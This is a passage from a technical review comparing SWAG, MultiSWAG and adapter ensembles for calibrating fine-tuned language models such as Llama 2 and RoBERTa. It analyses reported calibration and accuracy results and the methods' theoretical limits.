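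Adapter papers choose the learning rate by other rules. During the snapshot phase, Marszałek and colleagues use the highest rate from ordinary fine-tuning, Onal and colleagues use half of it, and Dubovik and colleagues use a tenth of the fine-tuning rate on Llama 2. By the SGD formula, these choices would change the variance by a factor of up to ten on the same data. Mandt and colleagues show that momentum also rescales the covariance without changing its shape, and the common setting of 0.9 makes the variance ten times what it would be without momentum. None of these settings reflects how uncertain the weights remain given the training examples.

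Using the theoretical learning rate would not solve the problem. Maddox and colleagues calculated it for image classifiers and found it roughly ten times too large to train with. They attribute this partly to gradient noise that does not reach every direction in weight space. This limitation would be worse for an adapter with thousands of weights per training example.

The scale factor adjusts the distribution's width separately, but choosing it by performance on validation questions fits confidence to known answers, much as temperature scaling does. This may well improve calibration, but the width is then determined by the validation set rather than by the prior and the training data.

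### What the adapter's distribution leaves out

SWAG covers only the adapter, which contains less than 0.1% of Llama 2 7B's weights, so it treats the frozen weights, the adapter's rank and the choice of layers as certain. This is a legitimate Bayesian model conditional on those choices, and a few hundred examples would provide little information about seven billion weights anyway. However, SWAG can't represent uncertainty about what Llama learned in pretraining. If the frozen weights encode a false claim that no training example addresses, Llama will probably repeat it with most sampled adapters.

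SWAG also differs from the true posterior because it covers only one basin. Maddox and colleagues expect the posterior of a deep network to be far from Gaussian even with unlimited data, with connected regions of good weights surrounded by areas of almost no probability. MultiSWAG covers several basins but gives each run equal weight, whereas the true posterior would weight each basin by its total probability.

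There is some direct evidence that SWAG's snapshots contain information about the shape of the posterior within their own basin. Maddox and colleagues measured the loss of image classifiers along the main directions of the SWAG covariance and found that the region of low loss was wide where the Gaussian was wide. They checked only directions in which the training run moved, and they expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in a random direction. The adapter experiments evaluated predictions and did not include this kind of check.

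### Averaging factors is not averaging products

An adapter changes the model only through the product $BA$, but SWAG averages and samples $A$ and $B$ separately, so the averaged factors can give the wrong product. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a product of 1, but their opposite signs cancel when averaged, giving (0, 0), which has a product of 0. The product can also be too large. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have a product of 1, but they average to (1.25, 1.25), which has a product of about 1.56.

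Researchers in federated learning, where several parties train adapters on their own data and a server combines them, have studied this problem closely. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) writes out the mismatch for two adapters. Multiplying the averaged factors gives

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\bigl(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\bigr)$$

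The last two terms pair one adapter's $B$ with the other's $A$. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls such products "chimeric", because the two matrices were trained on different data and their product matches nothing either party learned. For two adapters, the second-order error in SWA's average is $\frac{1}{4}(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2)$.

The error is therefore large only when both factors differ a lot, as they can between independent runs, which start from different random values of $A$. Within one run, the error is usually tiny. If each factor changed by 5% between two snapshots, the error would be about a quarter of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.06% of the product. *CFLoRA* (2026) warns that the error builds up over repeated rounds of averaging and further training. SWA avoids this build-up because it doesn't feed the average back into training.

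Rotating one adapter's factors to align with the other's before averaging reduces the mismatch without changing either adapter's product. But according to *FedPA-LoRA* (2026), alignment does not in general remove the mismatch.

Sampling has a related problem. If $\xi_B$ and $\xi_A$ are the random deviations of a sampled adapter from the mean, its product is

$$(\bar B+\xi_B)(\bar A+\xi_A) = \bar B\bar A + \xi_B\bar A + \bar B\xi_A + \xi_B\xi_A$$

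*Improving LoRA* uses this expansion for noise added to protect privacy, but the algebra is the same for SWAG. The last term grows with the square of the scale, so doubling the spread of the weights more than doubles the spread of the products. A Gaussian over the factors also does not give a Gaussian over the change to the model. For example, a Gaussian fitted to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with the correct means, variances and correlation gives samples of the form $(z, z)$, where $z$ is a standard normal number. Their products are $z^2$. The average product is correctly 1, but the standard deviation is 1.4 when it should be 0, since both original products are 1. Within one run, this distortion should be small as long as the spread is small compared with the factors.

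### A Gaussian over a small matrix

Marszałek and colleagues proposed a method called B-LoRA-XS that freezes both factors and trains a small square matrix $R$ between them. In the notation used here,

$$W = W_0 + BRA$$

The frozen factors come from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks the pretrained matrix $W_0$ into components ordered by size. The method keeps the $r$ largest components, so $BA$ is the best rank-$r$ approximation to $W_0$. Training changes only the $r^2$ entries of $R$, or 64 per matrix at rank 8, and SWAG runs only on those entries.

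Marszałek and colleagues designed the method to save parameters, but it also removes the factor-averaging problem. With $B$ and $A$ fixed, the change to the model is linear in $R$, so averaging several $R$ matrices is exactly the same as averaging the products, and a Gaussian over $R$ gives a Gaussian over the change to the model.

The practical saving is smaller than the drop from 9.4 million stored numbers to 74,000 at rank 8, because the projected method usually needs a higher rank to be as accurate. Marszałek and colleagues report a saving of 5 to 15 times for comparable or better results on four text classification tasks.

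Dubovik and colleagues extended the work and measured how calibration depends on $K$, the number of stored deviations, which sets the rank of the low-rank part of the covariance. The table gives ECE in percentage points, followed by NLL, on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing). The ordinary adapters have rank 8 and the projected ones have rank 16.

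| $K$ | CoLA, ordinary | CoLA, projected | MRPC, ordinary | MRPC, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no SWAG | 12.5 / 0.93 | 9.6 / 0.52 | 8.6 / 0.73 | 7.9 / 0.45 |
| 0 | 12.2 / 0.77 | 6.8 / 0.40 | 9.4 / 0.76 | 7.8 / 0.43 |
| 2 | 7.8 / 0.38 | 4.7 / 0.37 | 5.6 / 0.33 | 3.7 / 0.27 |
| 5 | 5.1 / 0.36 | 3.8 / 0.35 | 4.0 / 0.28 | 5.1 / 0.30 |
| 10 | 3.7 / 0.35 | 4.6 / 0.37 | 5.1 / 0.33 | 5.0 / 0.33 |
| 20 | 3.2 / 0.36 | 5.1 / 0.36 | 5.3 / 0.31 | 4.2 / 0.32 |

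At $K = 0$, SWAG adds only independent noise to each weight. For ordinary adapters this barely changed ECE, so most of the improvement came from moving the weights together along the stored deviations. The projected method did about as well with two deviations as with 20, while ordinary adapters needed about five. The remaining differences are mostly within the variation between runs, typically one to two points of ECE.

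Marszałek and colleagues conclude that the covariance between weights has a low rank after projection. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that predictions on these tasks hardly change when SWAG keeps more directions, and it does not measure the covariance of the true posterior. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because the projected adapters modify four kinds of matrix per layer and the ordinary ones only two. Both papers also print the covariance formula without the usual division by $K-1$. If the code follows the printed formula, a larger $K$ also widens the distribution, so the table mixes the effects of rank and scale.

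They also report that SWAG on ordinary adapters varies a lot between runs, while the projected version is stable. The detailed results support this on some tasks, but not all. On MRPC, the standard deviation of the NLL was 0.127 for ordinary rank-8 adapters and 0.013 for projected rank-25 ones. On SST-2, a sentiment task, it was about 0.03 to 0.07 for ordinary adapters and at most 0.014 for projected ones. On CoLA, both were stable. On RTE, the projected method at rank 25 was the least stable of all, with a standard deviation of 0.239.

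Freezing $A$ and $B$ makes the posterior easier to approximate, partly because it makes the model smaller, but it also treats even more of the model as certain. When Dubovik and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ARC-Easy at rank 32, accuracy was 82% with frozen matrices from the SVD and 38% with random ones. These runs used a Laplace approximation instead of SWAG, but the projection limited what the adapter could learn. We can't tell from any distribution over $R$ whether the subspace was a poor choice.

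### Can a poor posterior still give good predictions?

A posterior over millions of weights affects a two-option prediction only through the gap between the two logits. If $g$ is the gradient of that gap with respect to the weights and $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance, the variance of the gap is approximately $g^\top\Sigma g$, so very different covariances can give the same variance.

In the earlier example with two directions, suppose a question's logit gap responds to the steep and flat directions in the ratio 1 to 0.1. The SGD distribution is too wide in the steep direction and too narrow in the flat one, but the errors cancel and the variance of the gap is exactly right. Such a question is typical of the training data, because the curvature in a direction roughly reflects how strongly training questions respond to it. For a question that depends only on the flat direction, the variance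 is 50 times too small. A poor approximation to the posterior may therefore work well on questions like those in the training data but fail on unfamiliar ones.

Experiments on image classifiers provide evidence that good calibration does not require a faithful posterior. Maddox and colleagues found that the theory's assumptions failed, yet SWAG had a lower ECE than ordinary training in all six combinations of network and small-image dataset, in one case 4.0 points instead of 18.7. The cruder diagonal version had a lower ECE than full SWAG in two of the six. They also estimated the covariance from averages over blocks of steps, a method with a stronger theoretical basis, but saw no improvement. *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2019) likewise found that SWAG lowered ECE in eight of nine comparisons.

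An exact posterior would not guarantee good calibration either. In the one-weight example, almost all the posterior probability lies on logit gaps above 5, where confidence exceeds 0.99. If the model is right on 70% of test questions, averaging over the exact posterior still leaves it nearly 30 percentage points overconfident. The model cannot represent adapters that disagree, and the prior allows very large logits.

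The quality of the approximation probably matters on larger models. Dubovik and colleagues fitted two kinds of Gaussian over $R$ for Llama 2 7B at rank 64. On ARC-Challenge, SWAG reduced ECE from 29.9 to 20.5 points, while a Laplace approximation, which derives the spread from the curvature of the loss, reduced it from 23.3 to 7.9. On ARC-Easy, SWAG's final ECE was lower, at 5.1 points against 8.5 for Laplace. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the approximation, because the two methods started from different checkpoints and the low learning rate during the snapshot phase may have made SWAG's Gaussian too narrow.

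A direct test would compare SWAG's predictions with those of a reference posterior, question by question, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that can approach the true posterior, could supply the reference, but it needs gradients over the whole training set and is impractical for ordinary adapters on large models. It may be feasible for a rank-8 $R$ adapter for RoBERTa-large trained on RTE, because the adapter has only about 6,000 trained weights and RTE has 2,490 training examples. If SWAG's predictions differed from the reference but were better calibrated, its benefit would have to come from something other than accurate Bayesian inference.

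Two experiments that need less compute would also help. The first would compare SWAG with independent random noise, choosing the best scale for each on the same validation questions. The $K = 0$ results above do not show which is better, because larger independent noise might have worked better. The second would fit SWAG to training sets of different sizes, with the learning rate and scale fixed, and measure whether the sampled adapters' predictions disagree more when there is less data, as predictions from posterior samples should.

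## What SWAG does to calibration on the task it was trained for

Comparing SWAG's predictions with the correct answers tests its calibration, whether or not its Gaussian resembles the true posterior. SWAG samples weights around an average, and on questions like those in the training set, its predictions are much less overconfident than those of the averaged weights alone. With a single training run, its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is smaller and less consistent. MultiSWAG gives the best results but needs several runs.

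### Llama 2 on four question sets

Onal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and the two ARC datasets, and tested each model on held-out questions from the same dataset. CommonsenseQA has no public test labels, so they tested on its validation questions and set aside part of the training data for validation. The figures are means over three training runs, with the standard error of the ECE in brackets.

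| Question set | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | point estimate | 77.9% | 0.68 | 9.1 (0.2) | 0.33 |
| | SWA | 81.2% | 1.00 | 14.9 (0.5) | 0.34 |
| | SWAG | 81.9% | 0.60 | 4.8 (0.4) | 0.28 |
| | MultiSWA | 83.3% | 1.00 | 8.0 (0.4) | 0.26 |
| | MultiSWAG | 82.8% | 0.49 | 4.7 (0.2) | 0.25 |
| CommonsenseQA | point estimate | 76.2% | 0.69 | 6.4 (0.4) | 0.35 |
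| | SWA | 77.0% | 0.89 | 14.2 (0.4) | 0.37 |
| | SWAG | 77.0% | 0.79 | 11.0 (3.2) | 0.36 |
| | MultiSWA | 78.8% | 0.63 | 7.7 (0.3) | 0.30 |
| | MultiSWAG | 79.2% | 0.59 | 4.7 (0.1) | 0.30 |
| ARC-Easy | point estimate | 78.3% | 0.68 | 8.3 (0.3) | 0.32 |
| | SWA | 82.7% | 1.06 | 14.2 (0.3) | 0.31 |
| | SWAG | 80.9% | 0.62 | 6.5 (0.7) | 0.29 |
| | MultiSWA | 83.7% | 0.74 | 9.6 (0.3) | 0.26 |
| | MultiSWAG | 83.7% | 0.53 | 6.4 (0.1) | 0.25 |
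| ARC-Challenge | point estimate | 57.8% | 1.14 | 30.3 (19.4) | 0.58 |
| | SWA | 63.5% | 1.87 | 27.9 (0.6) | 0.63 |
| | SWAG | 62.3% | 1.12 | 10.9 (1.5) | 0.53 |
| | MultiSWA | 67.3% | 1.19 | 14.9 (0.7) | 0.50 |
| | MultiSWAG | 66.5% | 0.91 | 4.9 (0.5) | 0.47 |

On OpenBookQA, SWA is 3.3 points more accurate than the point estimate, but its ECE is 14.9 points rather than 9.1, and its NLL is about 50% higher. SWAG, which samples adapters around the same average, lowers the ECE to 4.8 points without reducing accuracy. MultiSWAG has almost the same ECE as SWAG but a lower NLL.

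On all four sets, SWA is more accurate than the point estimate but has a higher NLL. Mean confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rises from 87% for the point estimate to 96% for SWA on OpenBookQA, and from 87% to 97% on ARC-Easy. Accuracy rises by only 3 or 4 points on these two sets.

### Averaging, sampling and extra runs

Averaging the results over the question sets shows what sampling and extra runs each contribute.

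| Method | Runs | Weights | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL without OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | 1 | mean | 76.1% | 17.8 | 0.41 | 1.27 |
| SWAG | 1 | sampled | 75.5% | 8.3 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| MultiSWA | 5 | mean | 78.3% | 10.1 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| MultiSWAG | 5 | sampled | 78.1% | 5.2 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The last column leaves out OpenBookQA because MultiSWA's NLL there is probably a copying error. The paper gives it as 1.00 with a standard error of 0.03, the same as for SWA. Averaging several models' predictions always gives a lower NLL than the models' mean NLL, unless they all assign the same probabilities to the correct options. MultiSWA's Brier score on OpenBookQA is 0.26 against 0.34 for SWA, so its models must have disagreed. On the other three datasets, averaging five runs lowered NLL by about a third compared with SWA.

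Onal and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to weight averaging combined with several runs, and the gain in calibration to Gaussian sampling. Sampling does improve calibration, and it slightly lowers average accuracy. But extra runs improve calibration by a similar amount. MultiSWA, which does no sampling within a run, matches single-run SWAG on NLL and has a lower Brier score on every question set. Sampling and extra runs have partly the same effect because both average over adapters that disagree.

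The effect of weight averaging itself is harder to establish, because the SWA adapters probably also trained for longer than the point estimates, and longer training alone can produce a similar result. On OpenBookQA, Yang and colleagues' point estimate after 5,000 steps had an ECE and NLL close to SWA's, though it was 2.5 points less accurate. On ARC-Easy, the longer-trained point estimate was 2 points more accurate than SWA, and its ECE was within a point of SWA's.

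Extra training might therefore explain much of SWA's higher accuracy and worse calibration. Testing the last snapshot of each SWA run as an ordinary point estimate would show whether it does, but the paper does not include this control. The comparison between SWA and SWAG avoids this problem because both use the same snapshots, so it is the experiment's clearest evidence that Gaussian sampling reduces overconfidence.

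### How much of the NLL gain is better calibration

Part of SWAG's lower NLL comes from its higher accuracy. One can allow for this, roughly, by comparing each method with a simple forecast of equal accuracy. Suppose a model's accuracy on a set is $a$ and each question has $k$ options. The simple forecast gives the model's chosen option a probability of $a$ on every question and divides the rest equally among the other options. Its NLL is

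$$-a\log a-(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

The table gives each method's NLL minus the NLL of this forecast. A negative value means the method's probabilities are more useful than a constant confidence.

| Method | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| SWA | +0.31 | +0.03 | +0.41 | +0.81 |
| SWAG | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
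| MultiSWAG | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

After this adjustment, single-run SWAG is no better than the point estimate on any of the four sets. Its lower NLL on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy is about what you would expect from its higher accuracy. MultiSWAG still beats the point estimate on all four, though only narrowly on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Easy.

This is consistent with the fall in ECE on OpenBookQA, because NLL also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and sampling may lower confidence in both. The adjustment is also crude because it treats every question as equally hard.

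### Where a single run falls short

On CommonsenseQA, single-run SWAG is worse calibrated than the point estimate. Its ECE is 11.0 points against 6.4, its NLL is 0.79 against 0.69, and its Brier score is slightly worse. The ECE has a standard error of 3.2 over three runs, which means the best and worst runs were about 10 points apart. SWAG is still better than SWA, so sampling helped, but not enough to undo the extra confidence of the averaged weights. MultiSWAG lowers the ECE to 4.7 points.

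On ARC-Challenge, single-run SWAG probably improved accuracy but not calibration. The reported ECE falls from 30.3 points for the point estimate to 10.9 for SWAG, but the 30.3 has a standard error of 19.4 and is probably a mistake. If two of the three runs had the same ECE and the third was an outlier, those two had an ECE of about 11 points, or about 7 if the paper used the other common formula for the standard deviation. Neither is higher than SWAG's figure. The NLL also hardly changes, from 1.14 to 1.12.

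OpenBookQA is the only dataset on which a single SWAG run clearly lowers ECE compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On ARC-Easy, the reduction is about 2 points.

### Limits of the experiment

The standard errors reflect variation between training runs but not the choice of test questions. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so an accuracy near 80% has a sampling error of about 1.8 percentage points. All the methods are tested on the same questions, which cancels part of this error in comparisons between them, but the small differences in accuracy between SWA and SWAG could still easily be due to chance.

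The lack of a temperature-scaling baseline is a more serious gap. SWA is accurate but far too confident, so a fitted temperature might correct it well. That would require running one adapter per question instead of 15, and SWAG would have to beat it to justify the extra computation.

Onal and colleagues tried many learning-rate schedules for SWAG and report no comparable search for the baseline. They also conclude that MultiSWAG is competitive with Laplace-LoRA, but the methods they compared started from different adapters.

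The choice of data matters for the question of small datasets because none of the four training sets is as small as the 640-example Winogrande set, where a correction is badly needed. Llama 2 is also an old model, released in 2023.

### SWAG as a baseline on RoBERTa

Dubovik and colleagues at Jagiellonian University later used SWAG as a baseline for their projected adapters on four text classification tasks with RoBERTa-large. The table compares ordinary rank-8 adapters with the same kind of adapter using SWAG, which stored 10 deviations. Each entry is the median of five runs.

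| Task | Training examples | Accuracy, ordinary → SWAG | ECE, ordinary → SWAG | NLL, ordinary → SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,490 | 87.4% → 87.7% | 12.5 → 7.8 | 1.07 → 0.39 |
| MRPC | about 3,700 | 91.2% → 91.2% | 8.6 → 4.8 | 0.73 → 0.32 |
| CoLA | about 8,600 | 87.0% → 87.4% | 12.5 → 3.7 | 0.93 → 0.35 |
| SST-2 | about 67,000 | 96.2% → 96.6% | 3.2 → 3.0 | 0.20 → 0.14 |

Single-run SWAG's results are stronger here than on Llama 2. Accuracy hardly changes, so the large falls in NLL come from better probabilities. With rank-2 adapters, ECE also falls on every task, from 12.3 to 9.1 points on RTE and from 11.6 to 4.9 on CoLA.

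The difference probably comes from the baselines. On RTE, MRPC and CoLA, the ordinary RoBERTa adapters had an ECE equal to 96% to 99% of their error rate, which shows that they gave almost all their wrong answers near-total confidence. The ratio was only 41% for the Llama 2 point estimate on OpenBookQA, so SWAG had much less overconfidence to remove there. SWAG lowered the ratio to 29% on CoLA but only to 63% on RTE, the smallest dataset.

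At SWAG's accuracy, the constant-confidence forecast would have an NLL of 0.37 on RTE, 0.30 on MRPC, 0.38 on CoLA and 0.15 on SST-2. SWAG's scores are within 0.03 of these on every task. SWAG has therefore removed a general excess of confidence, but its probabilities are little more informative than a single well-chosen confidence level for every example. Temperature scaling might do as well, but this experiment does not include it either.

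Dubovik and colleagues started the RTE and MRPC runs from weights already fine-tuned on MNLI, a much larger dataset about whether one sentence implies another. These runs are therefore also not pure tests of learning from a few thousand examples.

### When SWAG overshoots

On SST-2, part of the variation between runs that Marszałek and colleagues complain of seems to arise because SWAG occasionally makes a model underconfident.

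With rank-2 adapters, the median ECE on SST-2 is only 2.0 points, but the standard deviation over five runs is 6.9. If four runs were near the median, the fifth must have had an ECE of about 17 points. Accuracy was close to 95.6% in every run, so overconfidence could account for at most about 4.4 of those points, and the fifth run must have been very underconfident. This is consistent with the NLL, whose reported spread implies an outlier of about 0.30. A model with 95.6% accuracy would have that NLL if its confidence were 78% on every question.

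The same can happen in a typical run when SWAG stores too few deviations. On MRPC, with rank-2 adapters and only two stored deviations, the median ECE was 11.2 points, although the model was wrong on 8.3% of questions. Overconfidence alone cannot raise ECE above the error rate, so at least part of the calibration error must be underconfidence. A wider Gaussian is therefore not always safer, and papers on SWAG should report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy as well as ECE.

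### Llama 2 with SWAG on a smaller matrix

Dubovik and colleagues also used Llama 2 7B, but there they applied SWAG only to the small matrix $R$. They began collecting snapshots at epoch 10, with a low learning rate.

| Question set | Rank | Accuracy, before → after SWAG | ECE, before → after | NLL, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 32 | 76.8% → 76.4% | 15.7 → 10.2 | 0.96 → 0.71 |
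| | 64 | 78.2% → 78.6% | 14.4 → 10.7 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| ARC-Easy | 32 | 82.2% → 82.4% | 12.8 → 6.3 | 0.89 → 0.61 |
| | 64 | 82.9% → 83.4% | 14.1 → 5.1 | 0.97 → 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 32 | 52.5% → 54.2% | 29.3 → 24.6 | 1.72 → 1.53 |
| | 64 | 61.8% → 62.3% | 29.9 → 20.5 | 1.97 → 1.46 |

SWAG reduces ECE and NLL in all six cases. On ARC-Easy, the result is close to that of Onal and colleagues, but on the other two datasets the remaining calibration error is about twice what they found.

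Accuracy changes by less than 2 points in all six cases, and by half a point or less in five of them. This fits the suspicion that extra training produced much of the accuracy gain in the original study, because these models had already trained for ten epochs when SWAG began. The evidence is not conclusive, because the low learning rate would also have kept the snapshots close together, leaving less for averaging to improve.

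Neither Jagiellonian study tested SWAG on full adapters in a model as large as Llama 2 7B, so the original results at that size still lack a direct replication. Other comparisons leave SWAG out. For example, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary adapters with Laplace-LoRA and two methods that learn a Gaussian during training, using the newer Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned on six question sets, including the 640-example Winogrande set.

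### Other uses of a single training run

In *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026) compared their method, which adds randomness to a model's attention weights, with baselines that included SWAG and a ten-run MultiSWAG. They found their own method the best calibrated before any rescaling. They tested on weather and time-series forecasting and the prediction of other numerical quantities, not on language, so the ranking may not carry over to multiple-choice questions.

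*ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) saves several adapters during one training run and averages their predictions directly, without fitting a Gaussian. On photographs of cauliflower and sweet pepper crops, where the model must label every pixel, this came close to an ensemble of full-model snapshots in both accuracy and calibration. The same experiment on question answering would be a useful test of SWAG, because fitting a Gaussian would be unnecessary if averaging the snapshots' predictions worked equally well.

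For generated text, the closest evidence comes from privacy research. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026) applied SWAG to rank-4 adapters for three models that answer questions about images in free text. They wanted to infer whether a model had trained on a particular document, so they needed to estimate the probability that similar models that had never seen the document would assign to the correct answers. Training many such models takes a lot of compute, so they sampled 15 adapters from one SWAG run. Because the datasets were small, they took snapshots more often than in the standard recipe.

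They then compared SWAG's samples with four adapters trained separately on random halves of the data. A model's score was the log odds it gave to the correct answer. The two groups' average scores for each document agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the scores varied less among the SWAG samples. As a result, a test designed to give false alarms on 3% of unseen documents gave them on 12.7% at a scale of 2. Raising the scale to 8 reduced this only to 9%.

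At a scale of 10, the SWAG scores varied as much as the scores from the separate adapters. By the paper's formula, that scale is 20 times the standard SWAG covariance, or about 4.5 times the standard deviation of the weights. Some of the gap between standard SWAG and the separate adapters arises because the adapters also differed in their training data, and four adapters give only a rough estimate of their spread.

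The study did not measure how often the models' answers were right at a given confidence, so SWAG's effect on the calibration of free text remains unknown. But if the same gap exists in Llama 2, the scale of 1.0 that Onal and colleagues used would capture only a small part of the disagreement between separately trained adapters. That would help explain why MultiSWAG gained so much from four more runs.

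## Ensembles of adapters compared with SWAG

SWAG samples adapters from the region around one training run, whereas an ensemble averages the predictions of adapters from several separate runs. Ensembles usually make heavily trained adapters less overconfident, but much of the overconfidence remains because separate runs make many of the same mistakes. Neither method is consistently better calibrated than the other.

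### How an adapter ensemble works

A LoRA ensemble consists of several adapters fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. One copy of the frozen model stays in memory and answers each question once with each adapter, and the ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of the resulting probabilities. Switching between adapters is easy because they are small. Wang and colleagues report that an adapter for LLaMA-13B takes up 30 megabytes and loads in a tenth of a second, while the model itself takes up 25 gigabytes and loads in about six seconds.

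Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, treat such an ensemble as an approximate posterior made of narrow peaks, one at each adapter. Their prior is a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights, which adds this penalty to the training loss, summed over the adapted matrices:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \bigl\|B^{(i)}A^{(i)}\bigr\|^2$$

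The penalty applies to the product $BA$, which is the actual change to the model. An ensemble averages predictions, so it also avoids the errors SWAG can make by averaging $A$ and $B$ separately. But the training objective is a sum of separate terms, one for each adapter, so it doesn't encourage the adapters to differ.

### Where the differences between adapters come from

The adapters in an ensemble normally start out as the same model and diverge only because of the random values in $A$ and the order of the training examples. Wang and colleagues varied these one at a time on CommonsenseQA. Varying either one made averaging useful, but varying the order helped more. In networks trained from scratch, the random starting weights usually matter most.

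A shared starting point may limit how far the adapters diverge. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this using the ensemble's spread, which is the average NLL of its members minus the NLL of the ensemble. If the ensemble averages log-probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, the spread is exactly the members' average disagreement with the ensemble:

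$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L(q_s) - L(q_{\text{ens}}) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\bigl(q_{\text{ens}}\,\|\,q_s\bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the NLL, $q_s$ is the prediction of member $s$, and KL measures how far apart two predictions are. With ordinary averaging of probabilities, the gain also depends on which answer is correct, but it is still zero when the members agree.

They trained small character-level language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately on the same text in different orders. If $b/T$ is the shared fraction of training, the fraction of spread lost, compared with fully independent models, was about

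$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Sharing the first half of training therefore removes about 63% of the spread. Pairs of adapters had a quarter to half the spread of pairs of fully trained models that branched from the same checkpoint. That checkpoint came 62.5% of the way through training, so by this formula the adapters kept about 8 to 15% of the spread between independent models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect a similar limit for methods such as SWAG, which use only the end of a training run.

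These models were continuing to learn from a large body of text. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples leaves much more room for models to disagree, and Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa runs disagreed on a fifth of the questions in one task. Mühlematter and colleagues even found that 16 adapters disagreed more often than 16 fully fine-tuned copies of the same image model when classifying skin lesions. They randomised $B$ as well as $A$, which may have increased the disagreement between adapters.

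Researchers can also increase the differences between ensemble members deliberately. In *POETS* (2026), which trains ensembles of language models for optimisation problems, raising the adapter rank from 16 to 256 made the members more diverse. So did bootstrapping, which gives each member its own random weights for the training examples. These weights come from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of them are zero. With 640 examples, each adapter would miss about 235, a large loss for such a small dataset. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried rewarding disagreement directly. This increased the spread but made the individual models worse, which largely cancelled the benefit.

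### Conflicting results

The reported benefits of ensembles over single adapters vary across four comparisons. Yang and colleagues averaged three adapters for Llama 2 7B after 5,000 training steps, and Onal and colleagues averaged five for the same model. Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, used two adapters for Qwen2 7B as a baseline for their own method. Mühlematter and colleagues averaged eight adapters for BERT-base, a much smaller model, on sentiment classification.

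| Model and ensemble | Dataset | Accuracy, one adapter → ensemble | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, three adapters | Winogrande S | 67.4% → 68.0% | 31.2 → 24.7 | 3.15 → 2.46 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 66.3% → 68.2% | 31.0 → 21.9 | 3.28 → 2.32 |
| | OpenBookQA | 78.7% → 79.3% | 16.1 → 13.3 | 0.99 → 0.87 |
| Qwen2 7B, two adapters | ARC-Challenge | 86.6% → 87.2% | 13.1 → 10.1 | 2.08 → 1.68 |
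| | CommonsenseQA | 85.3% → 85.8% | 14.4 → 10.4 | 2.56 → 1.93 |
| | OpenBookQA | 90.2% → 90.2% | 9.6 → 7.1 | 0.99 → 0.75 |
| Llama 2 7B, five adapters | OpenBookQA | 77.9% → 78.0% | 9.1 → 9.0 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 76.2% → 76.8% | 6.4 → 4.5 | 0.69 → 0.65 |
| | ARC-Easy | 78.3% → 77.5% | 8.3 → 6.6 | 0.68 → 0.67 |
| BERT-base, eight adapters | SST-2 | 91.6% → 92.7% | 5.9 → 3.8 | 0.29 → 0.21 |

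On SST-2, the ensemble was also more accurate than Laplace-LoRA (92.7% against 90.7%) and had a lower NLL (0.21 against 0.25). Their ECEs were nearly equal. But SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples, so this result is weak evidence about small datasets.

Wang and colleagues reach the most favourable conclusion, reporting considerable gains in accuracy and calibration from averaging five LLaMA-13B adapters, with or without regularisation. Their figures are closer to those of Yang and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. On ARC-Challenge, their ensemble still had an ECE of 19 points, compared with 22 for the three Llama 2 adapters. On the two MMLU subject areas, with about 400 training examples each, its ECEs were 28 and 40 points. These figures appear to be for adapters without strong weight decay, because the NLLs are also very high.

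Balabanov and Linander averaged the predictions of five adapters for Mistral-7B. On CommonsenseQA, the single adapters' loss began to rise after a few epochs, and averaging greatly reduced this rise. On the two MMLU subject areas, averaging made no significant difference. They attribute this to the adapters overfitting the small training sets before learning anything general.

### Shared mistakes limit the benefit

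The results for the small Winogrande set show why three adapters helped so little. Mean confidence, calculated as accuracy plus ECE, was about 98.6% for a single adapter and about 92.7% for the ensemble. If every adapter is nearly certain of its answer, averaging lowers confidence only on questions where the adapters split two to one, by about a third. The 5.9-point fall therefore means that they split on about 18% of questions and agreed on the other 82%.

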